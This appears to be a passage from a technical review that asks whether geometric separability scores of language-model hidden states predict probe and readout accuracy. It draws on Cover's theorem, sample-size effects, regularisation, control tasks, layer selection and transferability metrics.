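### Do hidden states meet these conditions?

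Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. In the middle layers of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, one direction accounted for up to 93% of the total variance, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In untrained copies of the model, the largest direction accounted for only 4–5%. If the classes in a task do not differ along a direction with 93% of the variance, the index for that task cannot exceed about 0.07. Deleting that direction would multiply the index by about 15 and leave Δ unchanged.

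The imbalance also differs between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two directions covered 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large values in those layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, while models without such values, such as Llama-3-8B, needed hundreds. Variance is still uneven in the Llama family. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports that in a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, 50 of 4,096 directions covered 47% of the variance for toxic texts and 40% for safe ones, compared with the 1.2% that equal spread would give.

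Some of this comes from individual coordinates. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the coordinate with the most variance accounted for about 9% of the total on average across the models. Standardising each coordinate would remove that imbalance, but it would not remove a dominant direction that combines many coordinates.

Readouts often use directions other than those with the most variance. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured the variance along the direction a probe uses to distinguish true from false statements. Across five tasks, that direction accounted for 0.5% to 17% of the variance. In four of the five, an orthogonal direction accounted for more, up to 36%.

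Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show how much this matters for a readout. They compared two linear readouts on hidden states from a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. The tasks were to tell true answers from false ones and positive reviews from negative ones. One readout used the difference between the class means as its weights. The other adjusted this difference for the within-class covariance, after adding a constant to the covariance matrix's diagonal. If the spread within classes were equal in all directions, the two readouts would be identical.

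They measured how often each readout ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. On held-out data this probability was 0.96–0.98 with the adjustment and 0.60–0.89 without it. If the readouts' outputs were Gaussian with equal spread in both classes, these figures would correspond to accuracies of about 89–93% and 57–81%. The real hidden states therefore resemble the last row of the table of two-dimensional examples, where correlated noise means that the class centres alone don't reveal a good readout.

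Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) came close to testing the index directly in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*. They used hidden states from short children's stories to predict which of 320 words came next. On Qwen3-8B, a readout that used the class means, scaled to equal length, as its weights was right 54% of the time. They then applied a different random rotation to each class's points around the class mean. This didn't change the class means or the total spread, so the index stayed the same, but accuracy rose to 100%. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has almost no overlap with the directions that distinguish the classes, so the rotation moved nearly all the spread into directions that don't affect classification.

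The same experiments show that total spread can rank models in the wrong order. From Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-32B, the average spread of a class, relative to the length of its mean vector, grew from 1.98 to 2.20, but accuracy still rose from 41% to 57%. Linear SVMs trained on the same hidden states were more accurate than the readout used in these experiments, but only by about 6 percentage points on average for models of this type.

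The evidence on whether classes are Gaussian is mixed. *Expected Attention* (2025) describes the values in hidden states as roughly Gaussian with a single peak, apart from a few extreme outliers. But accuracy depends on the tails, because that is where errors occur. Avidan and colleagues derived a formula that estimates accuracy for many Gaussian classes from the spread along the most important directions. It overestimated accuracy in every model they checked, and the tails were heavier than Gaussian ones. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) also found heavy tails in the vector lengths of image models.

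A single correction for each model removed most of the error. For Qwen3-32B, Avidan and colleagues increased the spread in the formula by 12%, and the predicted accuracies for the 320 words then correlated at 0.96 with the real ones. They fitted the 12% to the real accuracies, so the result describes the model well but is only partly a prediction. Across 36 models of language, images and sound, the size of the correction closely followed how heavy the tails were.

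The assumption that classes have equal covariances is also doubtful. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared the covariances of pairs of classes in GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large. On their scale, identical covariances score 0, and equally large covariances with no directions in common score 1.41. The covariances of sentences about computer science and lines from Shakespeare differed by about 1.25 in both models, while those of hateful and other tweets differed by 0.42 and 0.49.

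With 100 sentences per class and 50 dimensions, part of any measured difference between the class covariances is sampling noise. The significance test compared each score with scores computed after shuffling the labels. Shuffling puts sentences from both classes in each group, so a large gap between the class means can make the covariances look significantly different. The difference is still large for the Shakespeare pair, but for tweets it was barely significant in one model and not significant in the other.

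Heavy tails are a more serious problem for Φ(Δ/2) than unequal covariances because they can make the formula overestimate the best accuracy a linear readout can reach. Unequal covariances alone make it underestimate that accuracy.

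## How does the amount of training data change the prediction?

The formula Φ(Δ/2) assumes that a readout has the best possible weights. A real readout gets its weights from a limited number of labelled examples. With few examples, a training set is linearly separable whatever its labels are, and a readout can perform poorly even when the classes are far apart.

### How many random labels can a readout fit?

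In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of a set of points a flat boundary can produce. Take *N* points in *d* dimensions and a readout without a constant term, so that its boundary passes through the origin. Assume that the points are in general position, which here means that no *d* of them lie on a common hyperplane through the origin. Of the 2ᴺ ways to give the points two labels, the number that are linearly separable is:

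*C*(*N*, *d*) = 2 × [sum of the binomial coefficients (*N* − 1 choose *k*) for *k* = 0 to *d* − 1]

The proof adds one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points allows at least one label for the new point. It allows both labels if some separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point. Forcing the boundary through a point removes one dimension, so *C*(*N*, *d* − 1) labellings allow both labels, which gives *C*(*N* + 1, *d*) = *C*(*N*, *d*) + *C*(*N*, *d* − 1). In a plane, all 4 labellings of two points are separable, as are 6 of the 8 labellings of three points and 8 of the 16 labellings of four points.

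If there are no more points than dimensions, every labelling is linearly separable. With exactly twice as many points as dimensions, half of all labellings are. In high dimensions, the separable fraction falls abruptly around this point. For *d* = 1,024, a random labelling is separable 99.97% of the time with 1,900 points, but less than 0.1% of the time with 2,200. Adding a constant term has the same effect as adding one dimension.

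Even with random labels, 1,000 hidden states of 1,024 numbers are therefore perfectly separable, unless identical inputs happen to get different labels.

The same thing happens with real hidden states. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, trained linear probes on six language models to detect which demographic group a sentence mentions. In one condition, 30% of the sentences mentioned a group and the rest had random labels. They used the same ranking score as Sadeghi and Becker, where guessing gives 0.5. The score stayed close to 1 on the training sentences at every sample size, but on held-out sentences it was between 0.67 and 0.73 after training on samples of 300.

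Nonlinear probes can fit arbitrary labels even more easily. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 probes had the right answer among their top ten guesses for at least 95% of the training examples. On test data, 165 of them did so at least half the time, and the other 426 less than 10% of the time.

Cover's theorem can also limit how much a readout could have memorised, but only if the readout's inputs were fixed in advance. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) describes a probe whose last layer is a linear readout of ten numbers. Such a readout can fit every labelling of at most 11 points, far fewer than the 48 training questions in the rarer class alone. However, nearly all of the probe's 53,781 weights are in the layer that computes those ten numbers, and the theorem does not limit what that layer can memorise. The paper's leave-one-out test is better evidence against memorisation,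 because the probe recognised 29 of the 48 questions (60%) when they were left out of training, compared with 37% expected by chance.

### Separability scores also overfit

Scores computed from class means can also look good by chance. Shuffling the labels of *N* points in two classes gives an average separability index of exactly 1/(*N* − 1), however the points are arranged, or about 0.001 for 1,000 points. In 1,024 dimensions with equal spread, a true index of 0.001 would mean a best linear accuracy of 84.4%, so an index this small is meaningful only if it clearly exceeds the shuffled-label average.

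The Mahalanobis distance has a larger bias. Hai and Li simulated 300 examples in 768 dimensions with no difference between the classes. The usual estimate of the distance was 3.24, which would imply an accuracy of 95% when the true value is 50%. To reduce the bias, they used cross-fitting, which estimates the gap between the class centres separately on two halves of the data and multiplies the two estimates. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they tend to cancel instead of being squared. This reduced the estimate to 0.50, which still implies an accuracy of 60%.

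### How well does a readout learn a task that really is separated?

The simplest trained readout uses the difference between the two sample means as its weights and puts the threshold halfway between them. If both classes are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction and each has *n* training examples, each coordinate of a sample mean has an error variance of 1/*n*, so each weight has an error variance of 2/*n*. Over *d* coordinates, these errors add about 2*d*/*n* to the squared length of the weight vector, which would be Δ², the squared distance between the true class means, if there were no error.

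On new data, the average output for each class is about Δ²/2 from the threshold. The outputs vary around that average with a standard deviation equal to the length of the weight vector. This gives:

accuracy ≈ Φ( (Δ²/2) / √(Δ² + 2*d*/*n*) )

With unlimited data, 2*d*/*n* vanishes and the formula becomes Φ(Δ/2).

| Training examples per class | Δ = 4, *d* = 1,024 | Δ = 4, *d* = 4,096 | Δ = 2, *d* = 1,024 |
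|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77% | 65% | 58% |
| 50 | 86% | 72% | 62% |
| 200 | 94% | 86% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 95% | 79% |
| Unlimited | 97.7% | 97.7% | 84.1% |

With 50 examples per class, the training set is certain to be separable in 1,024 dimensions. The readout still reaches only about 86% accuracy, although the true distance of 4 allows 97.7%. The amount of data can also reverse the ranking of two tasks. A readout for the less separated task (Δ = 2) trained on 1,000 examples per class is slightly more accurate than one for the better separated task (Δ = 4) trained on 20. Comparing tasks by separability therefore works best when their training sets are the same size.

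*Before the Choice* (2026) shows how steep this learning curve can be. The study trained a probe on a language model's hidden states, each containing 5,376 numbers. As the training data grew from about 218 simulated worlds to 421 and then 852, the probe's score on a control task rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752. Someone who stopped at 218 worlds might have concluded that the hidden states contained little of this information. Hai and Li similarly argue that a chance-level result in a bias audit may only mean that the sample was too small.

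*Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) derives a more general formula for the same kind of readout, without assuming equal spread. The formula uses the distance between the class centres relative to the spread, the difference in spread between the classes, the effective number of directions in which a class varies, and the amount of variation along the line between the centres. More training examples reduce the error from misestimating the centres, but not the error from variation along that line.

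They tested the formula on image networks and on recordings from monkey brains, but not on language models. A readout on ResNet-50 distinguished pairs of image categories that the network had not been trained on, with an average accuracy of 92.0% from one example per category and 98.6% from five. The formula predicted the errors for individual pairs well, including some pairs where accuracy was much higher on one category than the other. In one pair of flowers, accuracy was 87% for prairie gentians and 44% for plumbagos. With few examples, the readout favours the class with less spread, but this bias fades as the training set grows.

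Sorscher and colleagues report that more dimensions make it easier to learn from few examples, which seems to contradict the table, but the two comparisons hold different quantities fixed. The table fixes Δ, so extra dimensions add only noise, and going from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions lowers accuracy from 86% to 72% with 50 examples per class. Sorscher and colleagues fix the distance between centres relative to the total spread. Spreading the same total variation over more directions leaves less of it along any one direction, which increases Δ. In the equal-spread formula, going from 256 to 1,024 dimensions in this way raises Δ from 2 to 4 and accuracy from 70% to 86%.

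The effective number of dimensions can matter more than the distance between centres. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) found that the effective number of dimensions explained most of the differences in accuracy between layers of image networks. In the human visual cortex, the differences in accuracy were explained by the distance between centres instead.

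### What does regularisation change?

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the quantity that training minimises. The penalty is usually λ‖*w*‖², where λ sets its strength. Logistic regression needs this penalty when the training data is separable, because otherwise doubling all the weights of a perfect readout would always improve the fit, and training would have no endpoint.

The penalty also changes the direction of the weights. In ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with this penalty, the weights for two classes point along:

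(*S* + λ*I*)⁻¹(*m*_A − *m*_B)

Here *S* is the within-class covariance estimated from the training set, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ is suitably scaled. The readout is the one from linear discriminant analysis when λ is close to zero, and the difference of means when λ is very large.

The difference of means does not account for correlated noise, while inverting *S* without a penalty amplifies errors in the estimated covariance. If the true spread is equal in all directions and there are more examples than dimensions, estimating the covariance multiplies the fraction inside Φ by about √(1 − *d*/(2*n*)). For Δ = 4 and *d* = 1,024, accuracy without a penalty is then about 91% with 1,000 examples per class and 76% with 600. The difference of means reaches 97% in both cases.

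As the number of examples falls towards the number of dimensions, the accuracy of the unpenalised readout approaches 50%. Accuracy can improve again with even fewer examples, when many weight vectors fit the labels perfectly and the training method picks the shortest. *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture* (2020) analyses this peak in the error for two Gaussian classes, in the limit where the numbers of examples and dimensions grow in proportion. The paper also reports that in some cases a suitable penalty gives the best accuracy any method could achieve with the same data.

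A very strong penalty would usually be a mistake for hidden states, because it moves the readout toward the difference of means, which did worse in Sadeghi and Becker's comparison. The best penalty strength, λ, depends on both the covariance and the number of examples, so it has to be chosen on validation data.

Hai and Li measured how the penalty affects the gap between training and held-out scores. The trends they fitted suggest that ten times as much data would shrink the gap by only 13–24% with their standard penalty, and by 49–57% with a penalty 100 times stronger. But a smaller gap does not guarantee a higher held-out score, because a strong penalty can also lower the training score.

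Theory can predict held-out accuracy quite precisely if the class means, covariances, penalty and amount of data are all known. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) derives an exact formula for any number of Gaussian classes in the high-dimensional limit, and finds that it also describes learning curves for two-class tasks on real data. But this prediction requires far more information than a single separability score contains.

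### Control tasks and random labels

Held-out accuracy can also mislead if a probe memorises something that recurs in the test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this problem for individual words, mainly using part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe can learn the tags only by recognising individual words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

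They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |

The two unrestricted probes did equally well on the real task, but the nonlinear one was much better at memorising words. Training on fewer sentences also increased selectivity for part-of-speech tagging, which suggests that the real task takes fewer examples to learn than the random tags. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0), so which layer looked better depended on the measure.

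*Model Internal Sleuthing* applied this method to 25 models, from BERT Base to Llama-3.1-8B. Linear probes for inflection, such as singular or plural, were about 90–100% accurate in English, with a selectivity of 0.4–0.6. Probes for a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", were 80–100% accurate in early layers, but their selectivity was close to zero. *Model Internal Sleuthing* attributes most of that accuracy to surface correlations. However, a word's spelling almost determines its dictionary form, so the real task and the control task both mainly require recognising the word. Low selectivity is therefore to be expected even if the hidden states identify every word perfectly.

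*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection, that high accuracy on a control task may depend on what the hidden states contain and not only on the probe's ability to memorise. Although the control task's tags are random, the hidden states may still contain the information needed to predict them, since word identity is enough. The paper's own method, which prompts a language model for the label, reached 74% on a control task, so it looked unselective even though the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

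*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes and treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. That inference is too strong, because a control task based on word identity does not rule out other shortcuts, such as prompt format.

A control has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly. Earlier positions in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one control shuffled the labels only among hidden states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of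 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B on a ranking score where 0.5 is chance.

A simpler test gives every example its own random label. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) ran this test on three models that process both images and text. It took 1,000 hidden states from each layer, randomly assigned half to each class, reduced them to 128 dimensions with PCA, and trained a linear probe with five-fold cross-validation. Average held-out accuracy was 48–49%, and no layer exceeded 53%. The same type of probe distinguished real images from blank ones with at least 99% accuracy at its best layer.

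This result rules out pipeline errors, such as a faulty data split, that would produce high scores for any labels. But it cannot reveal a shortcut. A held-out example's random label has no connection to the training labels, so accuracy should be about 50% however much the probe memorises. In Hewitt and Liang's control, by contrast, a word keeps the same random tag whenever it recurs, so memorisation raises the held-out score.

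### Do wider hidden states make probes more accurate?

In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) trained linear probes on the last layer of models from different families to tell whether a prompt described a positive or negative emotion. They tested the probes on emotions missing from the training data. Probes were clearly more accurate on models whose hidden states had more than about 2,000 dimensions. Teo and colleagues conclude that models need enough dimensions to represent abstract concepts linearly.

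The comparison cannot show that width is the cause. Wider models usually also have more layers and parameters, and often more or better training data, any of which could move the two classes further apart. Width alone should make a readout harder to train, as the table showed for a fixed Δ. Teo and colleagues cite a bound on the complexity of linear readouts that grows with √(*d*/*N*), where *N* is the number of examples. But this does not explain better accuracy on new data, because higher complexity means that a readout can fit more labellings, including random ones.

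Some of their other results suggest that width isn't decisive. They inserted steps that compress information inside three models, then fine-tuned the models, leaving the width of the final hidden states unchanged. Probes for harmful prompts became less accurate on all three, though the drop was smaller for Qwen2-7B. Hai and Li's results also show little effect of width. Qwen2.5-7B has hidden states more than four times as wide as GPT-2 Small's, yet when 30% of sentences mentioned a group, the held-out scores of the two models' probes differed by at most 0.014. That task depends on single words such as "man" or "woman", though, so it may not need as capable a model as recognising an emotion does.

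A better test would be to train models of different widths on the same data, keeping everything else as similar as possible. A check that takes less compute is to give every probe the same number of inputs. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) projects hidden states onto 64 random directions to see how much information survives, and the same projection could give hidden states from different models the same width. If probes on the larger models remained more accurate, the number of inputs could not explain the difference. But random projection also discards signal. If the spread is equal across 1,024 dimensions, projecting down to 64 lowers Δ from 4 to about 1, and the best linear accuracy from 97.7% to about 69%.

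## In real language models, do separability scores track the accuracy of trained readouts?

Separability scores often track the accuracy of trained classifiers across the layers of one model or the classes of one task. The evidence is more mixed for comparisons between models, and when two tasks are compared, the one with the higher separability score can even have the lower accuracy.

### DirectProbe's clusters

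Zhou and Srikumar tested DirectProbe, which merges examples with the same label into clusters, on five early language models and five tasks. The training sets had 4,282 to 42,081 examples. To turn the clusters into a classifier, they gave each test example the label of its closest cluster. They compared this rule's accuracy with that of the best of 21 trained classifiers (one logistic regression and 20 small neural networks).

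The table shows how strongly the two accuracies correlate across the five models. The last column leaves out BERT-large, which had by far the lowest accuracy on four of the tasks.

| Task | Labels | Best trained accuracy | Correlation, five models | Without BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic role of prepositions | 46 | 72–80% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Semantic function of prepositions | 40 | 83–90% | 0.88 | 0.64 |
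| Part of speech | 17 | 90–95% | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Semantic relation between nouns | 10 | 83–86% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Grammatical dependency | 47 | 89–92% | 0.94 | 0.87 |

These correlations are high for four tasks, but each is calculated from only five models. They compare two classifiers on the same test examples, so they do not show that geometry alone predicts accuracy. They also do not apply only to linear readouts, because a neural network beat logistic regression in 18 of the 25 combinations of model and task.

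Linear separability of the training examples barely predicted test accuracy. In 24 of the 25 combinations, DirectProbe found exactly one cluster per label and a linear SVM fitted the training set perfectly, yet the best test accuracy ranged from 72% to 95%. The exception, RoBERTa-large on parts of speech, had a best test accuracy of 94.3%, higher than either BERT model, even though the classes were separable in both BERT models.

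Within a task, the smallest distance between clusters with different labels was more informative. Across the 12 layers of BERT-base, this distance and the best accuracy both rose and then fell. Fine-tuning the model on a task, which means training all its weights further, increased both. Most errors involved labels whose clusters were close together. For the semantic roles of prepositions, the closest 54% of label pairs accounted for 97% of the errors.

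Across tasks, however, the relationship was reversed. In the last layer of BERT-base, semantic roles had the largest minimum distance (0.778) and the lowest accuracy (77.5%), while parts of speech had the smallest distance (0.301) and the highest accuracy (93.6%). Over all five tasks, the correlation was −0.91. The amount of data probably explains part of this, because adding examples can only bring convex hulls closer together, and the part-of-speech task had about four times as many training examples. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two preposition tasks had equally large training sets but minimum distances of 0.778 and 0.333.

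### Choosing a layer

Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden State Variability of Pretrained Language Models Can Guide Computation Reduction*, proposed a score for choosing which layers of a model to fine-tune. For *K* classes, the score is:

ν = (1/*K*) trace(Σ_w Σ_b†)

Σ_w is the average covariance within the classes, Σ_b is the covariance of the class centres, and † marks the pseudo-inverse, which stands in for the inverse when a matrix has none. A low ν means good separation.

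With two classes, ν is twice the within-class variance along the line between the centres, divided by the squared distance between them. Unlike the separability index, it ignores spread at right angles to that line. If the classes are Gaussian and equally common, with the same covariance, the difference-of-means readout has an accuracy of exactly Φ(1/√(2ν)). However, ν does not account for the accuracy that a trained readout can gain by subtracting correlated noise.

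Xie and colleagues computed ν for the 24 layers of RoBERTa-large on six tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. They then trained a classification head on each layer and measured its performance on held-out data. On every task, heads trained on layers with a lower ν performed better. On the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, ν accounted for 97% of the variance in performance between layers. The best layers were usually in the middle of the network. Results for a second model, DeBERTa, were similar.

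This is good evidence that ν can help choose a layer, but the 24 layers are not independent tests. Each layer adds to the vector from the layer below, so neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and tend to have similar scores and accuracies. The result also doesn't show that a given ν corresponds to the same accuracy on different tasks.

A simple test for linear separability is much less useful here for identifying the best layer, because nearly every layer passes it. Gao and colleagues applied one to the training examples of six datasets at 28 layers each. An SVM separated the examples perfectly in 152 of the 168 cases, including every layer for sarcastic headlines. The true number may be higher, because the SVM's training sometimes stopped before converging.

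### Class means and trained readouts

Avidan and colleagues compared their class-mean readout with trained linear SVMs. For each of 36 models, they used 90% of the hidden states to compute the means and train the SVM, then tested both on the remaining 10%. The task for the language models was again to identify one of 320 words in a children's story. The correlations in the table measure the extent to which the same classes were easy for both readouts.

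| Type of model | Models | Average correlation across classes | SVM's average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 15 | 0.87 | 4.7 points |
| Sound | 3 | 0.82 | 8.8 points |
| Language, next word | 14 | 0.76 | 6.3 points |
| Language, masked word | 4 | 0.58 | 12.1 points |

Masked language models, such as BERT, predict a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. Avidan and colleagues say it is an open question what additional structure the SVM exploits in these models. One possibility is correlated noise within the classes. Adjusting the means for within-class covariance, as Sadeghi and Becker did, would test this. If the adjustment closed most of the 12-point gap, correlated noise would be the likely cause.

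The class-mean readout is also a linear readout, so this is another comparison between two classifiers. The formula that Avidan and colleagues derived from the geometry of the classes comes closer to an independent prediction. For Qwen3-32B, the formula's corrected predictions correlated at 0.96 with the class-mean readout's accuracies, which correlated at 0.76 with the SVM's. If the errors in the two steps are unrelated, the formula's predictions would correlate at about 0.73 with the SVM's accuracies and account for roughly half of their variance between words.

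The total spread of a class predicts accuracy much less well. In Qwen3-8B, words with the same spread relative to the length of their mean vector typically had accuracies about 12 percentage points away from the average.

The direction of the spread also matters when comparing models. For each word, Avidan and colleagues identified a main rival, the word whose class mean lay in the direction where the first word's hidden states varied most. Across six models, from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-32B, the share of the spread in the rival's direction fell with each increase in size, from 0.24 to 0.18, as accuracy rose. This share ranked all six models correctly by accuracy, but so would their number of parameters, so models of equal size would provide a better test.

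### Why can capacity fall while probe accuracy stays high?

Chun and colleagues found a case where a separability measure and probe accuracy clearly diverged. They gave 256 nested true-or-false expressions, each with 31 operations, to the model Ministral 3 8B Reasoning. It worked through the operations in a fixed order, wrote down each result, and got every step right in 251 of the 256 expressions.

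Chun and colleagues took the hidden states from layer 20 at fixed points in the model's text and grouped them by whether the correct result of one step was true or false. They calculated the manifold capacity of the two groups and trained linear probes to tell them apart. Capacity and the probes' test accuracy both peaked just before the model wrote the step's result. Capacity then fell almost to its baseline, but probe accuracy stayed above 90% while the model solved the next two steps. When a later step needed the earlier result, the capacity for that result rose again, though to a lower peak.

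Chun and colleagues distinguish retention from readiness. They interpret high probe accuracy as a sign that the hidden state still contains the result, and high capacity as a sign that the result is arranged for use in the next computation. They suggest that the model moves a finished result out of the directions it is currently using and brings it back when needed.

Several findings support this. Capacity still rose at the later step when the prompt made the model replace the logical expression with asterisks, so the rise did not depend on the model writing out the earlier results. The direction that separated true from false while the model solved a step was also mostly at right angles to the direction that separated them when a later step used the result. Capacity was higher for earlier results that received more attention from the later step (a correlation of 0.72), but attention copies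 information between tokens, so it may itself have raised the capacity.

A simpler explanation is that probe accuracy and capacity measure different things. Probe accuracy shows whether training can find one direction that separates most examples. Capacity depends on how many random dimensions are needed to separate all of them, so it can fall when hidden states start to vary in other ways, even if the original direction still separates most examples.

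For example, suppose the first of 100 coordinates is +1 for true and −1 for false, and in the other 99 the hidden states of each class fill a ball of radius 1/3. Separating the classes then takes about 11 random dimensions, which gives a capacity of 0.19. If the radius grows to 3, perhaps because the hidden states also contain information about the next step, separating them takes about 89 dimensions and capacity falls to 0.02. But the first coordinate still identifies the class every time, and a linear readout trained on 128 examples per class would make almost no errors.

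The results on Boolean expressions are compatible with both explanations. Low capacity alone does not show that the model can't use a result, because its later layers have trained weights and can read a particular direction, as a probe can. A useful test would be to train a probe on hidden states from the point where the model solves a step, then apply it unchanged at later points. If its accuracy dropped while newly trained probes stayed accurate, the result would have moved to a different direction. If the old probe still worked, other variation in the hidden states would more likely explain the fall in capacity.

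Capacity also rose and fell in two other models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, and in a task about whether applicants met a set of criteria. The comparison between capacity and probe accuracy, however, comes from Ministral on the Boolean task.

### Choosing a model without training a classifier

Engineers often have many language models they could fine-tune. Transferability scores are meant to rank these models without fine-tuning each one. Two common examples are the H-score and LogME.

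The H-score compares the covariance of the class means with the total covariance. For two equally common classes, its original form equals Δ²/(Δ² + 4), where Δ is the Mahalanobis distance between the class means. The best linear accuracy is never below this value, whatever the shape of the classes, but this guarantee is useless when Δ is less than 2, because the value is then below the 50% accuracy of guessing. LogME assumes a linear relationship between hidden states and labels and calculates the probability of the labels, averaged over all possible weights, so it is closer to a linear readout than to a purely geometric measure.

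*TransformerRanker* (Garbas, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) compared separability scores with the performance of fine-tuned language models. Averaged over six tasks, the correlation was 0.88 for the H-score, 0.86 for LogME, 0.84 for a linear probe and 0.68 for a nearest-neighbour method. The H-score and LogME therefore predicted performance after fine-tuning slightly better than the linear probe did. But fine-tuning changes the hidden states, so this does not show that the two scores would predict the accuracy of a readout on a frozen model equally well.

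A high correlation may also arise because the same models always perform best on the benchmark. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) tested this in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, using a common benchmark of 11 image models. They used a weighted rank correlation, which gives the best models more influence and equals 1 when two rankings agree completely. LogME averaged 0.57 and the H-score 0.55. GBC, a score based on the overlap between classes, averaged 0.01. A ranking based mainly on model size, and identical for every dataset, scored 0.91.

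When Singh and colleagues removed the larger versions of models from the same family, every score fell below 0.6 on all but two datasets. The size of a score difference was also hard to interpret. On a dataset of pet photographs, a LogME difference of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy difference anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points.

The original LogME experiments on language models have a similar weakness. As Singh and colleagues point out, RoBERTa was the most accurate model on all six tasks. Four of these tasks had only four candidates, namely RoBERTa, a smaller version of it and two smaller versions of BERT. One fixed ranking of these four models would have been exactly right on four of the six tasks and swapped one neighbouring pair on each of the other two. LogME's correlations of 0.53 to 1.00 therefore don't show that it can identify which model suits a particular task.

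Different scores can also give sharply different results on the same data. In *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025), LogME ranked models of surgical video well, with a rank correlation of about 0.83 on two datasets. TransRate, another transferability score, tended to rank the better models lower.

### Scores that ignore the labels

Some scores do not use labels. *Layer by Layer* (2025) examines the layers of language models with measures such as prompt entropy, which describes how spread out the hidden states within one prompt are. RankMe, a score developed for image models, estimates how many dimensions a set of hidden states effectively uses. Such scores cannot rank tasks that use the same texts. For example, a set of reviews gets the same score whether researchers label them by sentiment or at random.

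Label-free scores can still help compare models. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) ranked 25 text-embedding models by three scores that describe how their representations change from layer to layer. On average, the scores correlated positively with the models' results on a standard benchmark, most consistently on its classification tasks. But the paper recommends one of the three scores only as a supplement to other ways of choosing a model.

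The failures are clearer in image models, where researchers have compared these scores directly with the accuracy of linear probes. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) suggests that RankMe cannot distinguish useful variation from noise, because spreading noise over more dimensions also raises the score. The study also tested α-ReQ, which measures how quickly variance declines from the highest-variance direction to the lowest. Among models with α-ReQ values below 1, those closer to 1 tended to have less accurate probes on three large datasets, even though a value near 1 is supposed to indicate good representations.

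RankMe also depends on the model's width, because it cannot exceed the number of coordinates. *IdEst* (2026) reports that two image models, DINOv3 ViT-L and the much larger ViT-7B, had similar probe accuracy but very different RankMe scores.

Even a reliable score would save little work for an engineer who only needs a linear head. Garbas and colleagues report that scoring a large language model on 22,000 sentences takes about a minute, most of it spent computing the hidden states. Calculating the H-score for 100,000 vectors takes 1.4 seconds on an ordinary processor. A linear readout needs the same hidden states and is quick to train, so the engineer can usually train it and measure its held-out accuracy directly.

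## Does separability predict how well the model's own output layer classifies?

A language model can classify text without a head or a probe. Given the prompt "I like this movie. Sentiment:", it scores every token in its vocabulary and is correct if "positive" gets the highest score. The output layer that computes these scores is a linear readout, but its weights were trained to predict the next token rather than to classify sentiment, so it can do far worse than the best linear readout. Separability therefore sets an upper limit on the output layer's accuracy but does not predict it.

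### Why separability is an upper limit

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, state this limit as a theorem. Suppose a dataset has two labels, A and B, and each is a single token. Call a token's row of weights in the output layer its output vector. If A and B were the only tokens, the model would answer A for a hidden state *h* whenever:

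(*e*_A − *e*_B)·*h* ≥ 0

Here *e*_A and *e*_B are the output vectors of the two labels. For any direction *u*, let *S*(*u*) be the share of hidden states on the correct side of the boundary that passes through the origin at right angles to *u*. Let *S*\* be the highest share that any direction achieves. The output layer uses one particular direction, *e*_A − *e*_B, so it cannot do better than the best one. Adding the rest of the vocabulary can only turn correct answers into wrong ones. Therefore:

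accuracy ≤ *S*\*

The two are equal if *e*_A − *e*_B points in the best direction and no other token ever outscores both labels.

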